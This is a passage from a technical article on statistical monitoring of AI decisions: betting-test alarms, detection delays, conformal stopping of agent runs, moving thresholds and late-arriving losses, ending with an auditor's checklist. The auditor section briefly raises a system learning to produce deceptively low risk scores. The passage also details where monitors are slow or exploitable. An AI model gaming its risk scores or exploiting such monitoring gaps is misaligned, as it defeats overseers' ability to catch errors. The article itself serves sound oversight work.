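per audited claim. It has to rise from ln 1 = 0 to ln 20 = 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0207 = 145 claims. The final doubling usually takes the money past £20, so the exact average is slightly higher, at about 157.

The same calculation gives the delay for other error rates:

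| True error rate | Average number of audited claims before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31 |
| 15% | 52 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 8% | 525 |
| 7% | the alarm may never come |

The multipliers suit a true rate of 10% because they are the ratios 0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95. If the true rate is 7%, the money tends to shrink even though the rate is above the 5% budget. An office that wants to detect an excess this small can use 1.4 and 0.979 instead, but this takes about 800 audits. For a loss L between 0 and 1, the original multiplier becomes 1 + (L − 0.05)/0.95.

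Errors also accumulate during the delay. If the office accepts 1,000 claims a week and audits 20 of them, 145 audits take just over seven weeks. By then it has accepted about 7,250 claims with some 725 errors, twice as many as its budget allows.

A long period with few errors makes the test slower to detect a later rise. After 200 audits at an error rate of 2%, the initial £1 has typically shrunk to about £0.0004. If the rate then jumps to 10%, the alarm takes about 520 more audits to sound. One remedy is to divide the initial £1 into twelve parts and start betting with a new part each month. A part that starts just after the jump must grow 240-fold to reach the £20 alarm threshold by itself, which takes about 265 audits. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds for the combined total.

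Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another remedy, which starts a new test at every observation and raises the alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ observations before a false alarm. For δ = 0.05 that is only 20 observations, so the office would need a much smaller δ.

### Detection delays in experiments

An office may want an alarm only if losses have become clearly worse than they were at calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper limit on the loss before deployment and a lower limit on the average loss since then, and raise the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The loss must have a known maximum, but the distribution may keep changing. In a test with handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only one type of altered image consistently triggered the alarm. These images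 had a simple geometric distortion that looked to a human eye like the mildest of the alterations.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the delay by having a second model label cases that nobody had audited. They then used audited cases to correct the loss estimated from those labels. If the model's labels imply a loss of 0.04 but understate the true loss by 0.02 on audited cases, the corrected estimate is 0.06. A poor model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

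In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 labels from the model. The table gives the approximate step at which the average loss exceeded its limit and the steps at which the alarms went off.

| Task | Limit passed | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with added model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

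The extra labels brought the alarm forward by only 30 to 40 steps. A better labelling model helped more. In the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small open-weight model. By default, the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a 5% limit would delay alarms further. In the image task, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

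Part of the delay arises because both methods monitor the average loss since deployment, and good early results keep that average low. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the expected loss at every step is within the limit. They use a betting test like the one above, but adjust the size of each bet to past losses. In their experiments, an alarm based on the raw average loss responded quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting tests kept false alarms within their limit but took longer to respond. They also find that delays are shorter for larger violations and longer for changes that come later.

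Timans and colleagues run one test for each candidate threshold and discard thresholds that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm limit applies to each threshold separately, so safely picking whichever surviving threshold looks best would require a correction for the number of thresholds.

### Stopping a multi-step run early

An AI agent may search for documents, call several tools and then write an answer. An error at any step can spoil the result, even if the answer looks fine. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, therefore treat the whole run as one case. Each step has a risk score S between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

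R = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − Sₖ).

Steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 give a run score of 0.16. An audit of past runs combines the losses of individual steps in the same way, and the conformal threshold rule then sets the highest acceptable run score. The proof assumes only that past and future runs are exchangeable, so steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

When runs change after calibration, the method gives more weight to similar past runs and adds a safety margin. The guarantee is then only approximate and depends on how quickly risk changes between similar runs.

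In the most realistic test, a simple agent answered questions using public text and a counting tool. Retrieval and tool use were then made harder. The target for the accepted loss was 0.08.

| Method | Accepted loss after the change | Share of runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the final answer only | 0.355 | 43.6% |
| Run score, fixed threshold | 0.229 | not reported |
| Run score, reweighted | 0.055 | 13.6% |

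The paper defines these losses as averages over all runs, including those the rule stopped. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives a loss of about 0.40 per accepted run for the best method. That method met its budget mainly by accepting few runs, but it still selected better than chance, since more than 90% of the harder runs contained a failure.

The early alarm is a betting test that the agent runs after each step. It compares the step's loss with the target and stops the run, or passes it to a person, when the accumulated evidence reaches 1/δ. If each step's expected loss, given the earlier steps, is within the target, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ.

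This guarantee requires the actual loss at each step. An agent can observe that loss while working only if something checks the step immediately, such as a program that validates a tool's output. If the alarm uses risk scores instead, the guarantee covers the scores, not the failures. Short runs also provide little evidence. With a target of 0.08, a fair bet returns at most 1/0.08 = 12.5 times the stake on a single failure, so an alarm set at 20 needs at least two failures. Opoku and Banahene do not report how early the alarm stopped failing runs.

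*CURA* (2026) measured the benefit of a similar alarm for agents that operate a computer. On reruns of 70 tasks that the agent had failed, the alarm fired on 38 and called in a stronger model. 23 tasks then succeeded, as many as when the stronger model was called every time. A version with a sequential guarantee had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%, within its 10% limit, but detected fewer failures early.

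### Moving the threshold after each loss

Instead of raising an alarm, the office can adjust its threshold after every claim. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use the update

new t = t + η(β − QL),

where η > 0 sets the size of the steps. With β = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.0095 after an accepted claim with a loss of 1. It rises by 0.0005 after a reviewed claim or an accepted one without loss. The rule needs no losses for reviewed claims, because QL is 0 for them.

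Adding up the updates over T claims gives

average accepted loss per case seen = β + (first t − last t) / (ηT).

If all scores are above 0, the office accepts nothing when t is at or below 0, so the threshold starts to rise again. It can therefore never fall below −η, and the average loss is at most

β + (first t/η + 1) / T.

With a first threshold of 0.2, the bound is 0.071 after 1,000 claims and 0.052 after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about the claims, so it holds even if they come from someone trying to defeat the rule.

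However, a period with few losses raises the threshold, which allows a run of wrong decisions later. Suppose 1,000 claims pass without any loss, so the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The system then proposes wrong payouts that all score 0.1. The office accepts 64 of them in a row before the threshold falls below 0.1. After that, it accepts about one claim in 20, and every accepted payout is wrong, with a loss of 1. The average loss per case seen still approaches 0.05, as guaranteed.

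Capping the threshold at 0.2 reduces the initial run of errors from 64 to 11. The bound still holds, since a cap can only lower the threshold. Larger steps also shorten runs of errors but make the threshold fluctuate more. In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot crossing a crowded area collided with a pedestrian at the smallest of four step sizes and crossed safely at the other three.

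*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) develops a method for organisations that cannot tolerate periods with too many errors, such as a hospital whose contract limits the error rate at all times. It bets in the opposite direction, using a threshold only after the evidence shows that it is safe. Each of 15 thresholds has a betting total that grows with every correct answer below the threshold and shrinks with every wrong one. The method uses the highest threshold whose total has reached the required level. Dividing δ = 0.05 among the 15 thresholds raises that level from 20 to at least 300.

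The method was tested on 160 sequences of medical and mathematical questions, ordered to make the task difficult. It never exceeded the target error rate, but in 9 of the 16 settings it released no answers. Adaptive conformal inference, another moving-threshold rule, exceeded the target at some point in 135 sequences. The tested method needs an automatic check of every answer, including those it doesn't release, and its proof allows the error rate to exceed the target by a small amount that shrinks as it releases more answers.

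### When losses arrive late

Audits and appeals can take months, and the office keeps accepting claims in the meantime. If each loss arrives only after D further claims, the argument for the moving threshold gives

average accepted loss per case seen ≤ β + (first t/η + D + 1) / T.

With D = 500, the bound after 10,000 claims is 0.102 instead of 0.052. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses a bound of the same form for robots that see the outcomes of their predictions after a delay.

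When results arrive late, the threshold can fall too far. In the example with a cap at 0.2, the office would accept 511 wrong payouts instead of 11, because the first bad result arrives only after 500 of them. The results still to come would then push the threshold down to about −4.65. Even with no further losses, the threshold would take about 9,500 claims to recover, and the office would send all of them to review.

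A betting test keeps its limit on false alarms if the office processes results in the order in which it accepted the claims. Using each result as it arrives can make the rule look worse than it is, because wrong payouts may lead to quick appeals while sound ones take months to confirm. Counting every claim without an appeal as sound makes the rule look better than it is. The office can avoid both errors by waiting the same fixed period before counting each claim.

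### What an auditor should ask to see

An outside auditor cannot judge the rule from its reported error rate alone. The auditor should ask for:

- The loss definition, including who measures the loss and which average the limit applies to.
- The calibration data, with dates, the version of the system that made the proposals, and any use of the same cases to train the score. The auditor should also count independent groups, such as storms, as well as claims.
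- The number of thresholds tried, along with any scores and targets that the office abandoned, since each was another chance to pass by luck. Opoku and Banahene recommend showing results for several target levels instead of one chosen by hand.
- The acceptance rate over time and for each type of claim. A sudden rise may mean that the system has learned to produce proposals with low risk scores.
- The audit record, which should list every claim with its score, the threshold at the time, its chance of audit, its loss and the date the office learned it. From this the auditor can recompute the weighted averages and the betting total, and see whether anyone restarted the test after bad results. Missing audits matter as well: if 5% of the selected claims have no result, the error rate in the full sample could be up to five percentage points higher than the recorded one.
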